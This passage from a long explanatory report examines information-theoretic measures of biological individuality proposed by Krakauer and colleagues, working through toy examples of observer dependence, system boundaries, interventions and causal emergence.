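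The formulas are better supported than these biological labels, which the mathematics does not determine and which changed between the two papers. In the preprint, an organism had a high A, and a colony had a high A* − A. A high nC suggested that the researcher had chosen the wrong unit, but by 2020 it indicated a third type of individual. In the preprint, A* − A was also expected to be high when a community and its environment had "complex synergistic relationships". But in the preprint's own example of synergy, where neither the system nor the environment predicts much alone, A* − A is negative.

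Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues originally proposed both formulas as measures of autonomy in a 2006 working paper. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues developed the proposal in *Autonomy* (2008). Their first measure, which is close to A, was the information shared between a system's consecutive states given the history of its environment. They found that it works well if the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not act synergistically.

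A works badly for a system that controls its environment. If termites keep their mound at a steady temperature, that temperature helps predict what the termites do next, and A leaves out everything the temperature predicts. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommended A* for a system in full control. When the system and environment influence each other, we can't tell from the correlations between them which one is responsible. Bertschinger and colleagues defined a "causal" measure for cases where we know how the two interact, but even then a synergistic effect, which depends on both together, can't be assigned to either one.

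In the 2008 paper, the right measure of autonomy depended on whether the system controlled its surroundings or they controlled it. The 2020 paper uses the two measures to find different kinds of individual, but a low A could still mean either that a system has little independence or that it firmly controls its surroundings.

### Unique, shared and synergistic information

To separate such cases, Krakauer and colleagues use a finer division called partial information decomposition, which the researchers Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. It divides I(S';S,E) into four parts:

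- Unique information from the system is available only from S, like a memory that has left no trace outside.
- Unique information from the environment is available only from E, like an approaching storm that the animal has not noticed.
- Shared information is available from either, as with the body clock and the sun.
- Synergistic information is available only from both together, as with the colony that switches on warm ground.

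Each of the earlier quantities is the sum of two parts:

A* = unique to the system + shared

A = unique to the system + synergistic

nC = unique to the environment + synergistic

I(S';E) = unique to the environment + shared

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that A* − A equals the shared information minus the synergistic information. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this difference as comparing nature with nurture. Shared information is what the system already carries about its environment, perhaps by inheritance, and synergistic information is what it can get only by continuing to interact with the environment.

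The four equations do not determine the four parts, because the identity A* + nC = A + I(S';E) means that one equation follows from the other three, and three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Someone has to define one of the parts separately, and Krakauer and colleagues admit that the definition is disputed. They refer readers to a special issue of the journal *Entropy*, published in book form as *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions* (2018).

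Definitions of shared information can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose S and E are independent fair coin tosses and S' records both. Under Williams and Beer's definition, S and E share 1 bit of information about S', despite being independent. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, define shared information through projections in the space of probability distributions, and their definition gives zero. A*, A and nC are each 1 bit under both definitions, so the choice of definition affects how a score is explained but not the score itself. A researcher using the first definition would conclude that all the information the system has about its future is also available outside it, while one using the second would conclude that none of it is.

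### A simulation with two units

Krakauer and colleagues tried out their measures on the smallest example they could build, with one unit as the system and one as the environment. Each unit is always in state +1 or −1. The probability that the system's next state is +1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−2h)), where h = δ + αs + βe + γse

Here α sets how strongly the system's present state influences its next one, β does the same for the environment's present state, and γ sets the influence of the two in combination. δ is a constant bias. The next state is +1 with a probability of 50 percent when h is zero and 98 percent when h is 2.

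They varied α, β and γ in two environments that the system could not affect. The first was random and took a new state at each step by the toss of a fair coin. The second was persistent and had a 98 percent chance of keeping its state from one step to the next. Setting one of the three parameters to 2 and everything else to zero gives these values in bits, once the units have run long enough to settle into their long-run frequencies:

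| What the system's next state depends on | Environment | A* | A | nC | I(S';E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own state (α = 2) | Either | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| The environment (β = 2) | Random | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| The environment (β = 2) | Persistent | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| The combination (γ = 2) | Either | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

With no combined influence and a random environment, organismal and colonial individuality were indistinguishable, and both grew with the system's memory. They diverged as γ increased. Colonial individuality was then clearest when α and β were low, so that most of what persisted came from the interaction. Organismal individuality began to disappear and survived only at high α. At high γ, colonial individuality also became almost indistinguishable from environmental determination, since the environment on its own no longer predicted much.

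The two measures also differed in the persistent environment when β was high and γ was low, with A* high and both A and nC low. Krakauer and colleagues describe this as adaptation, because the system has internalised information that would flow in from outside if the environment were random.

The third row of the table casts doubt on that description. With α at zero, the system has no memory. It copies the environment at every step, and its present state predicts its next one only because the environment rarely changes. A thermometer in a slowly cooling bath would have a high A* for the same reason. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems, but here A* is high even though the system has no memory. A is zero in this case, so calculating both measures would reveal the problem.

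A can also mislead. Suppose the system keeps its own state with α = 2, while the environment copies the system. A* is then 0.87 bits and nC is zero, as we would expect of an independent system, but A is only 0.17 bits. In both cases the system and the environment agree about 96 percent of the time. To find out which one affects the other, a researcher would have to know the transition mechanism, or change one unit and see whether the other changes too.

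Maxwell Ramstead, who works on a rival theory of individuality, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine. He said the framework applies equally well to any kind of system and needs some way to separate living things from hurricanes. He also doubted that an organism could use these quantities to keep itself in existence. Krakauer and colleagues partly agree. They write that an individual also needs a mechanism to monitor its internal state and correct errors. They rely on this requirement to distinguish biology from the rest of physics, though none of the three measures tests for it.

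### Where does an individual end?

The simulation began with a boundary drawn between the two units, but in nature researchers would have to find it. The preprint suggested starting with a few variables and moving others from the environment into the system until autonomy stops increasing.

Let ΔS be the variables they move. The organismal individuality of the larger system is

A* + I(ΔS';S|S') + I(S',ΔS';ΔS|S)

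The second term measures how much the old system adds to our knowledge of the new part's future, and the third measures how much the new part adds to our knowledge of the whole's future. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the total cannot decrease. Krakauer and colleagues show that A cannot decrease either.

As a result, adding almost anything with a memory to a system will raise its score. If two units like the one in the first row of the table have no influence on each other, each has an A* of 0.87 bits and the pair has 1.74. By this standard, two cats on different continents are more of an individual together than either is alone, and no system can score higher than the collection of everything anyone has measured.

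Including a second animal's limbs is unlikely to improve our prediction of the first animal, and for this reason the preprint had argued that the process would stop sooner. But the A* of the enlarged system also includes predictions about the limbs themselves, and a leg's present position is a good guide to its next position.

Environmental determination (nC) can fall as well as rise when ΔS joins the system, because ΔS's influence on the old system no longer counts towards nC, but any outside influence on ΔS now does. Finding the boundary with the lowest nC is not enough to identify an individual, because nC is always zero when the system includes everything and nothing is left outside to add information.

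In their 2020 paper, Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot find exact boundaries without a penalty for size. They do not propose one, and the choice of penalty can change the result. Suppose one species scores 1 bit and a pair of species scores 1.6 bits. Dividing by the number of species gives 1 for the single species and 0.8 for the pair, so the single species scores higher. Subtracting half a bit for each species gives 0.5 for the single species and 0.6 for the pair, so the pair scores higher.

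Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, used a much larger simulation, with 1,024 possible species that help or harm one another at random, reproduce according to how well they are doing, and mutate into other species. They ran it 10,000 times at each of several mutation rates, for 100,000 generations per run. They measured how well the present populations of a group of species predicted their future populations, and normalised the scores by group size.

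At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and the best groups had five or six. At a mutation rate of 0.04, the best size fell to three. Just above that, single species scored highest, and beyond about 0.05 no population lasted long enough to predict anything. When Rajpal and colleagues made every species affect every other equally, they found no such organisation in groups larger than two. The best group size therefore depends on how the species interact, and is not produced by the correction for size alone. But the figure of five or six is specific to this normalisation, and Rajpal and colleagues say that researchers will need to develop proper normalisation methods before they can compare scores across data sets.

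### Visitors to an exoplanet

Krakauer and colleagues hope for a procedure that visitors to an exoplanet could use to identify individuals. The measures partly suit this purpose because they apply to chemical concentrations as easily as to the firing of neurons.

The visitors would still have to decide what to measure and how often. Krakauer and colleagues say that their theory does not explain how to identify the best variables, and that the choice of time scale is critical. The unit in the first row of the table has an A* of 0.87 bits over one step, 0.38 over ten and 0.02 over fifty. A visitor who checked everything once a second would find individuals everywhere, because even a puddle's state predicts its state a second later very well. A mouse's state predicts very little about the mouse a century later, so a visitor who checked once a century might count only rocks as individuals.

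Krakauer and colleagues answer that few of these choices can be known in advance. They expect the search for individuals to support them, because only a good choice of variables and time scale will reveal information passing into the future. This would work much like the test of macrovariables in physics. But without an agreed penalty for size, the visitors would have no fixed standard for comparing choices.

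They would also have many candidates to compare. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which gives 1,022 ways for ten variables and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Rajpal and colleagues could examine only a sample of 10,000 combinations for each group size. In 2020 the researchers told Quanta Magazine that they were nowhere close to having useful algorithms, and five years later Rajpal and colleagues were still working with simulated data.

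A planet also has only one history. The probabilities in the simulated ecosystem changed from generation to generation, so Rajpal and colleagues estimated them by comparing thousands of runs at the same generation. Visitors could do this only if they had many similar colonies to compare, and to find those they would already need to know what counts as a colony. Otherwise they would have to estimate the probabilities from frequencies over time, which works badly for anything that ages.

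Doubrovinski's preprint *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) raises a further difficulty, in a comparison it describes as provisional. The framework treats each candidate individual as a fixed set of variables and compares it from one step to the next, but a bacterium that swims out of the measured patch of water or divides in two does not remain a fixed set. If the visitors assign one variable to each patch of water, they will lose track of the bacterium as soon as it moves. They could instead assign variables that travel with the bacterium, but first they would have to identify it.

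## Does a system's measured individuality change with the observer?

Suppose the visitors to the exoplanet agree on what to measure, how often to measure it and where the system ends. Suppose they even know the transition mechanism, the tables that give the probability of each next state. To calculate A*, they still need the reference distribution, which gives the probabilities of the present states. A visitor could take these probabilities from her own knowledge, the history of one colony or a population of colonies, and each source may give a different A*.

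Three small examples, made up for this report, show how large the differences can be. They use bits, variables that are either 0 or 1.

### A bit that never changes

Imagine a bit that keeps its value forever. Nothing could carry its past into its future more faithfully. Because the next state S' always equals the present state S, someone who knows S has no uncertainty about S', and H(S'|S) is zero. Therefore

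A* = H(S') − H(S'|S) = H(S)

A* is 1 bit if 0 and 1 are equally likely, 0.469 bits if one of them has a probability of 0.9, and zero if the value is known, even though the bit behaves the same way in all three cases.

On the epistemic reading, three observers could give these answers. The first has never looked at the bit, so she follows the maximum-entropy principle and gives each value a probability of 1/2. The second has learned that nine in ten bits of this type are 1s. The third has looked at the bit. They all use the same variable and nobody has changed the bit, so their answers differ only because they have different information.

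A frequentist can count over time or across a collection. A single bit that is always 1 has that value 100 percent of the time, so its A* is zero. In a collection of 1,000 bits that never change, half stuck at 0 and half at 1, A* is 1 bit. Neither answer depends on what anyone knows, but someone has to choose between them. Counting over time also produces an odd ranking, in which a steadily blinking light is more of an individual than a rock. A bit that flips at every step spends half its time in each state, and its present state predicts its next one with certainty, so its A* is 1 bit, compared with zero for a bit that never changes.

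The physical reading works better here, at least for some bits. If the bit is a magnet's direction and no outside field favours either one, the two directions fill equal volumes of the space of microstates. Weighting by volume then gives every observer an A* of 1 bit. But in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein and colleagues treat such magnets as an exception. Usually one macrostate, thermal equilibrium, fills more than 99.99 percent of the volume available at a given energy. An ant colony in a sealed box reaches equilibrium only long after the ants have died and decayed. Weighting by volume would give the living colony's states almost no probability, so the resulting A* would measure almost nothing about living ants.

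### The observer who knows everything

A* can never be greater than the entropy of S, so it is zero for anyone who is certain of a system's present state, whether the system is this bit, a cat or a colony. The same is true of A. If the observer also knows the state of the environment, nC is zero as well. By these measures, a fully informed observer finds no individuals of any kind, even though she can predict what the cat will do next at least as well as anyone else.

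Carnap faced a similar problem with the physicist who knows every molecule in a cup of tea. Someone who regards entropy as a measure of ignorance, as Zhang does, can accept that the tea has no entropy for that physicist. The zero is harder to accept for individuality, because A* was supposed to detect that the bit persists, and the bit persists whether or not anyone has looked at it.

However, the fully informed observer knows not only the bit's value but also that if it had been 0, it would have stayed at 0. That fact is part of the transition mechanism, but her calculation of A* leaves it out because her reference distribution allows only one value. She could instead use her uninformed colleague's distribution and get his answer of 1 bit. Her own result of zero means that looking at the bit again would tell her nothing new about its future, even though its later value still depends on its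 earlier one.

Jaynes based thermodynamic entropy on the macrovariables an experimenter had chosen, not on everything she happened to know. Biologists could similarly base the reference distribution on a public description, such as "a colony of this species in June". Two ecologists who accept the description and the same survey data would then get the same A*, even if one of them had private knowledge from looking inside the nest that morning. They would still have to choose a description, though, and "a colony of this species" can give very different probabilities from "this colony in its tenth year".

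### A colony on warm ground

The environment matters for the colony that switches between active and quiet on warm ground and never switches on cold ground. In bits, the colony flips when the environment is 1 and keeps its value when the environment is 0. Suppose the colony is equally likely to be active or quiet at either temperature. We can then vary the probability that the ground is warm.

An ecologist who sees the colony but not the ground is as uncertain about the colony's next state as she is about the temperature, so nC equals the entropy of the temperature and A* equals 1 bit minus that entropy. Someone who knows the temperature but has not seen the colony can predict its next state no better than by tossing a coin. Seeing the colony then removes all of his uncertainty, so A is always 1 bit.

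| Probability that the ground is warm | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Known to be 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The colony follows the same rule in every row. In the top row, it has no organismal individuality and as much colonial individuality as one bit allows. In the bottom row, A* is also at its maximum and the environment adds no information, so the colony is what Krakauer and colleagues call informationally closed.

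Two ecologists could disagree about which row applies for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with observers. They may be studying colonies in different climates. If the ground is warm half the time in one place and a tenth of the time in the other, both are right, and each would get the other's result at the other's site. A* then depends on where the colony lives rather than on who measures it. The same kind of variation occurred in the two-unit simulation, where a unit that copied its environment went from an A* of zero to 0.70 bits because the environment had become more persistent.

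Or the ecologists may be watching the same colony, but only one of them has a thermometer. If the ground is warm half the time, A* is 1 bit for her, because she always knows the temperature, and zero for her colleague. A* therefore depends on what the observer knows, but the two measures already allow for this, because A is calculated for someone who knows the environment. On average, her A* equals the A her colleague would calculate if he borrowed her temperature records.

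An experimenter could also control the temperature. If she keeps the nest in a cold box, the colony never switches, so it is another bit that never changes. In a warm box, it switches at every step. By counting over time, she would get an A* of zero in the cold box and 1 bit in the warm one. To justify the bottom row of the table for the cold box, she would need many colonies, half of them active and half quiet.

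An observer who is simply wrong is a different case. Suppose the ground is warm half the time, but an ecologist believes it is warm only a tenth of the time. She calculates an A* of 0.531 bits and gives the colony a probability of 0.9 of staying as it is, but it stays the same only half the time. We can measure how badly she predicts by her average surprise, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gave to what happened. Hers is 1.74 bits per step, while someone who gave even odds would score 1 bit. Anyone who keeps a record of the colony can show her that her figure is wrong.

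### Two bits that swap values

The last example has two bits, X and Y. They start as independent tosses of a fair coin and swap values at every step.

An ecologist who measures only X counts Y as part of the environment. X's next value is always Y's present value, so X's present value does not help predict its next one. A* is zero and nC is 1 bit, which makes X look like a tornado that exists only because of its surroundings. Her colleague measures both bits, X and Y. Each present combination leads to exactly one next combination, and all four are equally likely, so A* is 2 bits. The ecologists can agree about every probability and still get different results, because the results depend on which variables they choose.

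The closest comparison is Jaynes's undiscovered argon, to which two chemists could correctly assign different entropies. Tseng and Caticha denied that a system has a single entropy. In the same way, X and Y have no single degree of individuality until somebody says which of them belong to the system.

But the ecologist who measures only X can tell from her own records that something is missing, whereas the chemist who had never heard of Whifnium had no instrument that could have shown her that argon comes in two kinds. X returns to its old value every two steps, so over many trials the ecologist would find that its previous value predicts its next one perfectly, although its present value does not predict the next one at all. If X were informationally closed, its past would add nothing once she knew its present. Jaynes advised physicists who see entropy fall to look for an overlooked variable,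 and she has just as good a reason to do the same.

She would miss the clue if she measured X only at every second step, because X would have the same value at every measurement. She would calculate an A* of 1 bit and an nC of zero, and conclude that X was a permanent individual that did not need its surroundings.

A third ecologist might record X together with a different variable, U, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Swapping the bits does not affect whether they match, so U never changes. X flips when U is 1 and keeps its value when U is 0, so X behaves like the colony on warm ground. All three examples can therefore describe a single process, in which X has an A of zero if Y is treated as the environment and 1 bit if U is.

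Having to look at both bits to work out U doesn't exclude it from X's environment, because someone who had only ever measured X and U would have to work out Y from those two, and could exclude Y for the same reason. Doubrovinski's definition of individuals faces a general version of this problem. It gives essentially the same results if we relabel a system's cells, but not if we recode the system in ways that mix cells together. He adds that if every recoding of a system's history is allowed, the history contains no division into parts at all.

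### What averages leave out

Mutual information is an average over many cases, and some critics think this makes it a poor guide to any particular individual. If nine in ten of the permanent bits are stuck at 1, A* for the collection is 0.469 bits. We can also calculate how much information each bit's present value provides about its next value from how much it raises that value's probability. For a bit stuck at 1, the probability rises from 0.9 to 1, which gives log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. For a bit stuck at 0, it rises from 0.1 to 1, which gives 3.32 bits. No single bit scores 0.469, and the rare bits score about 20 times as much as the common ones, although all of them persist equally well.

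Goldstein and colleagues' example of the heater raised the same problem for Gibbs's formula, which gave an entropy that no actual room had.

*Information and Causality in Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2020) directs the criticism at the theory of Krakauer and colleagues. Promise Theory describes a network of agents by what each agent promises to do and what it agrees to accept from others. Burgess assumes that every agent is independent unless it accepts some influence from outside. He believes this approach reveals more about an interaction than mutual information does, because entropy formulas rest on averages over many occasions. He also points out that a joint probability, such as the probability that the colony is active while the ground is warm, assumes a "godlike" observer who can see both at once, but news of one always takes time to reach the other. Burgess therefore labels mutual information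 with the observer who assesses it.

He accepts that the delay is negligible for most biology, and that the two approaches agree where they overlap. The delay matters even less for A*, because an observer can record a colony's state at two times and compare them. For A and nC, she has to match records of the colony with records of the ground, so the clocks need to agree to well within one time step.

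The objection to averages is more serious. Doubrovinski avoids them by measuring the information in a single object as the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Suppose we try to follow an object by looking for its information a moment later. If the object is a plain block of identical cells, a very short program can reproduce it, so its information is easy to "find" anywhere, even in empty space. If its pattern is complicated, we can find the information only where the object has gone. An average over randomly chosen patterns hides this difference, because most of them are complicated and the plain block gets almost no weight.

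Whether the averaging is a fault depends on what the biologist wants to know. To learn how faithfully a species passes on its differences, she needs the average over a population. If she has found one strange organism on a distant planet, she has no population to average over, and an average over imaginary copies will depend on how she imagines them.

### Does it follow that there are no facts about individuals?

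These examples do not by themselves show that individuality is only a matter of opinion. Heritability is a similar case. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that is due to genetic differences. Nearly everyone has genes for five fingers on each hand, and many people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of the number of fingers is low. It would be higher in a population with more genetic variation in fingers. In both populations, it is a fact that genes help build hands.

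Similarly, the permanent bit's A* can be anything from 0 to 1 bit, but every observer can agree that a 0 will stay 0 and a 1 will stay 1. In the colony example, the rule about warm ground is the same in every row of the table. Once observers also agree on the variables, the time step and the reference distribution, they will all calculate the same A* unless someone makes a mistake. An observer who knows another person's choices can also calculate A* for that person. Jaynes thought relativity should already have taught scientists that a quantity can depend on the observer without being arbitrary.

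Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, object that the measures of Krakauer and colleagues depend on which states a researcher happens to observe. Those states depend in turn on how the system started and how long the researcher watched. Yang, Pan and Zhang argue that living things respond flexibly to their environments because of how the two interact. In their view, this mechanism does not change from moment to moment, so a measure of the ability to respond flexibly should not depend on the observed states.

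Yang and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own present value and those of its two neighbours. For each of the 256 possible rules, they ran a row of ten cells for 200 steps from every possible starting pattern. They calculated the mutual information between a single cell's present and next values, which is A* with the cell as the system. For some rules, the result varied considerably with the starting pattern.

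For example, suppose ten cells form a ring and each copies the neighbour on its left at every step. If they all start at 0, nothing changes and A* is zero. If they start as alternating 0s and 1s, each cell flips every time and A* is 1 bit. If they start as five 1s followed by five 0s, each cell keeps its value in eight steps out of ten and A* is 0.28 bits.

This variation comes from the starting pattern, not from an observer. The pattern is a fact about the cells, so two researchers who watch the same run will get the same number. It isn't obvious that a measure of individuality should ignore such facts. If the mechanism is a table of how atoms move, it is the same for a living cat and a dead one, so a measure that depended only on the mechanism could not tell them apart. Yang and colleagues' argument works better for larger-scale variables such as "active" and "quiet", because a colony's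 death changes the table itself. They remove the dependence on observed states by treating all present states as equally likely, as if an experimenter had set them at random.

Knowing that the mechanism is fixed also does not help a researcher who cannot find out what it is. Doubrovinski constructs two systems that have the same history. Each contains two copies of a pattern, and the copies never change. In one system, nothing can pass between them. In the other, a hidden channel would carry a disturbance from one copy to the other, but no disturbance ever occurs. Any measure calculated from the history alone must give the same result for both systems, although the copies are independent in one and connected in the other.

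So the variation in the number does not show that there is no fact. Observers who measure different speeds for a car can still agree that there is a car, whereas the ecologists in the example of the swapping bits disagree about what they are measuring. X and the pair are different systems, so it is not surprising that their scores differ. Everyone can check the score that the measures give each candidate, but the scores do not establish which candidates are individuals. It can be a fact that the colony scores 0.531 bits, with these variables and in this climate, even if it is not a fact that the colony is one individual.

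### Filters and useful patterns

Krakauer and colleagues also hope to show that individuals exist independently of the observer. They compare a choice of variables and time scale to a filter. A pattern that shows up in infrared may be invisible in ordinary light, but it is there before anyone builds an infrared camera. In their 2014 preprint, they suggest that a good grouping of measurements will keep behaving in a coordinated way, which gives researchers grounds to believe in it, while a bad grouping will not. By 2020 they expected the search for individuals to give each choice of variables and time scale "relative support". On this view, individuality is a matter of degree, and the evidence for an individual comes from many filters together.

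This approach helps somewhat with the swapping bits. The pair has an A* of 2 bits whether we compare its states one step apart, two steps apart or a hundred. X alone scores zero over any odd number of steps and 1 bit over any even number. Changing the filter therefore changes X's score but not the pair's, which is a reason to regard the pair as the better candidate for an individual. But a larger system never scores lower than one of its parts, and in a world of only two bits the pair has no environment that could influence it. The pair would therefore have done well even if the bits had no effect on each other.

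Krakauer and colleagues also suggest that natural selection may act on individuals that observers have difficulty detecting. If so, selection provides a reason to prefer one reference distribution. Selection can favour some colonies over others only if they differ, whether or not an ecologist knows how. The relevant probabilities are then the frequencies in the actual population. For 1,000 permanent bits, half of them stuck at each value, these frequencies give an A* of 1 bit for every observer. Using them is probably the best choice for biologists who study evolution, though not for a planet with only one organism.

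One deflationary reply is to keep the useful descriptions and stop looking for a deeper fact behind them. Krakauer and colleagues cite the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana as a forerunner for his theory of autopoiesis, which describes a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing itself. Maturana also held that everything said is said by an observer, and that something becomes a unit when an observer distinguishes it from a background. On its own, this account of units gives an ecologist no reason to treat a colony as a unit rather than an arbitrary handful of ants.

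The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered such a reason in 1991. He argued that a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them piece by piece, even if the description is imperfect. An arbitrary handful of ants fails this test, because treating them as a unit doesn't help anyone predict what they will do. Dennett's answer to the problem of the fully informed observer was that beings who could predict the world atom by atom would still miss something real if they never noticed the patterns that let the rest of us predict it with far less effort.

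Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. The swapping bits are such a case. In one description, X and Y trade values at every step, and in the other, a permanent bit U determines whether its neighbour X alternates or stays fixed. The descriptions are equally short, and both predict every future state with certainty. A deflationist can accept both, but a realist who thinks only one divides the world correctly needs other evidence, such as what happens when someone changes X and leaves everything else alone. Even then, "everything else" could mean Y or U, and these are different experiments. Flipping X with Y held fixed changes U, whereas flipping X with U held fixed requires changing Y too.

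## Can individuality be defined without reference to an observer?

A system's A* depends on the probability of each of its present states, and observers can get those probabilities from different sources. A researcher can avoid this by setting the states herself, or by calculating the highest A* that any probabilities could give. She can also count only the information that the system needs to keep existing, or look for variables that other observers could translate into their own terms. These methods all reduce the observer's influence, but someone still has to decide what to measure.

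### Setting the state instead of observing it

Krakauer and colleagues describe an individual as carrying information into its future. In *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, Bourrat (2024) takes this to mean that the individual's earlier states help cause its later ones. Krakauer and colleagues' measure, A*, cannot show this because it measures only association. In the simulation with two units, a unit with no memory scored 0.70 bits on A* because it copied an environment that rarely changed.

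Bourrat's remedy is an intervention, which changes the system's present state without changing anything else that affects its next one. If Ŝ is a present state that an experimenter has set in this way, the causal measure is

Â = I(S';Ŝ)

She can choose each state at random, as doctors assign patients to treatments in a trial. The environment then doesn't influence her choice, so any remaining connection between Ŝ and S' must be due to the system. For the unit that copies its environment, Â is zero. Intervening also corrects the opposite mistake. When the environment copied the system, A fell to 0.17 bits, but Â is 0.87, the same as if the environment did nothing.

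Bourrat argues that Â and A are equal in the model that Krakauer and colleagues use. The last example shows that they can differ, as does the colony that switches between active and quiet on warm ground. If the ground is warm half the time, A is 1 bit. But an experimenter who makes the colony active without controlling the temperature cannot predict whether it will be active at the next step, so Â is zero. Bourrat is right that the experimenter has to allow for the environment, but to calculate Â she averages the colony's behaviour over both temperatures before measuring the information. A measures the information separately at each temperature, using the probabilities she would have observed without intervening.

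The experimenter can recover the missing bit by controlling the ground as well. In 2008, Nihat Ay, one of Krakauer's co-authors, and Daniel Polani proposed a measure called information flow. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes it as the mutual information between a set of interventions and their effects. Bourrat notes that Ay and Polani had a version in which the experimenter also holds the environment in a chosen state. If she holds the ground at either temperature, 1 bit flows from the colony's present state to its next one, whatever the climate.

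Controlling the environment can also hide something that belongs to the system, as A did for termites that regulate the temperature of their mound. Bourrat analyses a model of this kind, in which the experimenter should hold one part of the environment fixed and let another vary. To choose which part to let vary, the experimenter must already know what causes what.

Even an experimenter who controls everything has to decide how often to set each state. Bourrat mentions three options: set all states equally often, match their frequencies in the population, or stay within a normal range. He thinks the choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) states that all the causal measures it compares need such probabilities. The experimenter's choice still affects the score of the bit that never changes, but the probabilities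 now describe an experiment that other people can repeat rather than anyone's beliefs.

### Giving every state the same weight

Observers would agree on the probabilities if they all set every state equally often. Hoel uses this rule to calculate effective information, a quantity that goes back to work by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2001. For a system with n states, it is

EI = (1/n) Σ D(sᵢ)

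where D(sᵢ) is the relative entropy between the next states that follow sᵢ and the average over all starting states. It measures how much difference it makes to start in sᵢ rather than somewhere else. If each of four states leads to a different next state, the effective information is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same state, it is zero, and it is also zero if each of them can lead anywhere with equal probability. Hoel's argument for equal weights is that the result then depends only on the transition mechanism. Nobody has to carry out the experiment, as *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out, because anyone with the table of transition probabilities can calculate the result.

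*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* also reports an argument that equal weights are the most reasonable choice for someone with no prior information, because they maximise entropy. This argument again raises the problem of what counts as one possibility.

In an imaginary species of beetle, each animal is red, orange or black for life. An entomologist who uses equal numbers of each colour in her experiment finds that a beetle's present colour gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information about its next one. Her colleague cannot tell red from orange, so he records only "reddish" and "black". If he uses equal numbers of reddish and black beetles, he gets 1 bit. If he uses her beetles, two-thirds of them are reddish, and he gets 0.918 bits. His first experiment gives equal weight to the states he can distinguish, and his second gives equal weight to the states she can distinguish.

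Hoel gives equal weight to each state in whichever description he is using, so a coarser description can have more effective information than a finer one. He calls this causal emergence. In one of his examples, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth it never moves. Its effective information is a little over half a bit. If we merge the first seven states into one, the system has two states and never leaves either, and its effective information rises to 1 bit.

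The weights produce all of this gain. In the eight-state description, the first seven states have a combined weight of 7/8. If we keep that weight after merging them, the score doesn't change. Merging states without reweighting them can never increase mutual information, so a coarser description can score higher only because it changes how often the experimenter sets each state. She can still use the higher score to identify which interventions have reliable effects, and Hoel compares a good description to a code that makes better use of a noisy telephone line. But the higher score doesn't show that the coarser description carries more information in the same experiment.

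*Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study that applied the idea to protein interaction networks in more than 1,800 species. Coarser descriptions generally gained more in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The review also mentions the objection that Hoel's method requires researchers to fix in advance how states are merged. It describes an alternative by Fernando Rosas and colleagues that avoids this requirement, but the alternative draws on partial information decomposition and so depends on a different disputed choice.

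Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges that some critics reject equal weights, and starts instead from two simpler quantities. A cause is sufficient to the degree that it makes its effect probable, and necessary to the degree that the effect is improbable without it. For the beetles, being red now is fully sufficient and fully necessary for being red later. The same is true of "reddish", and both results hold however common each colour is, as long as more than one is possible. Hoel makes a similar point about a logic gate that always copies its own output. We can say that being 1 now is necessary for being 1 next only if we consider what would have happened at 0, and we can't learn that from a record of a gate that was always 1. The fully informed observer's A* is zero for the same reason.

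But the beetle example is unusually simple. If a system is noisy and has more than two states, how necessary a cause is depends on how often the other causes occur, and Hoel still weights the causes equally. He now follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones instead of picking a single best description. He discards any that misrepresent the finer dynamics and measures what each step adds. A researcher therefore has to choose a path rather than a single scale.

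Bourrat gets a similar result by a different method, dividing Â by the entropy of Ŝ. All three beetle experiments then score 1, but so does a single bit that never changes, however little information it stores. Bourrat therefore suggests applying the ratio only to systems whose entropy exceeds a minimum, which the observer has to choose.

### The highest score that any probabilities can give

Instead of agreeing on one set of probabilities, observers can try them all and report the highest score. Shannon used this method to define the capacity of a communication channel. Applied to a system's present and next states, it gives

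C = max I(S';S)

where the maximum is over all reference distributions. For the bit that never changes, the highest score comes from equal odds, so C is 1 bit. An observer who expects a 1 nine times in ten gets this answer, and so does one who has already looked at the bit, because neither of them uses her own probabilities.

Using capacity also settles the disagreement about the reddish beetles. The two-colour description has a capacity of 1 bit, whatever beetles the colleague has in stock. Hoel's eight-state system has a capacity of 1 bit both before and after merging, because an experimenter can get 1 bit from the finer description by setting the system to the eighth state half the time.

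Equal probabilities do not always maximize the information. Suppose that an occupied ants' nest has a 50 percent chance of still being occupied a year later, while an abandoned nest stays abandoned. If half the nests are occupied, a nest's present state carries 0.311 bits about its state next year. The maximum is 0.322 bits, when 40 percent are occupied. If nobody intervenes, however, almost every nest will eventually be abandoned, and an A* calculated from those long-run frequencies will be close to zero. The capacity of 0.322 bits is what nests could carry if somebody kept refilling them.

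Capacity therefore measures what a system could do under the most favourable conditions, even if those conditions never occur. A cat's capacity might depend partly on states that no cat has ever been in. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* describes a way to limit this by considering only states close to the system's current one, but someone then has to decide how to measure closeness.

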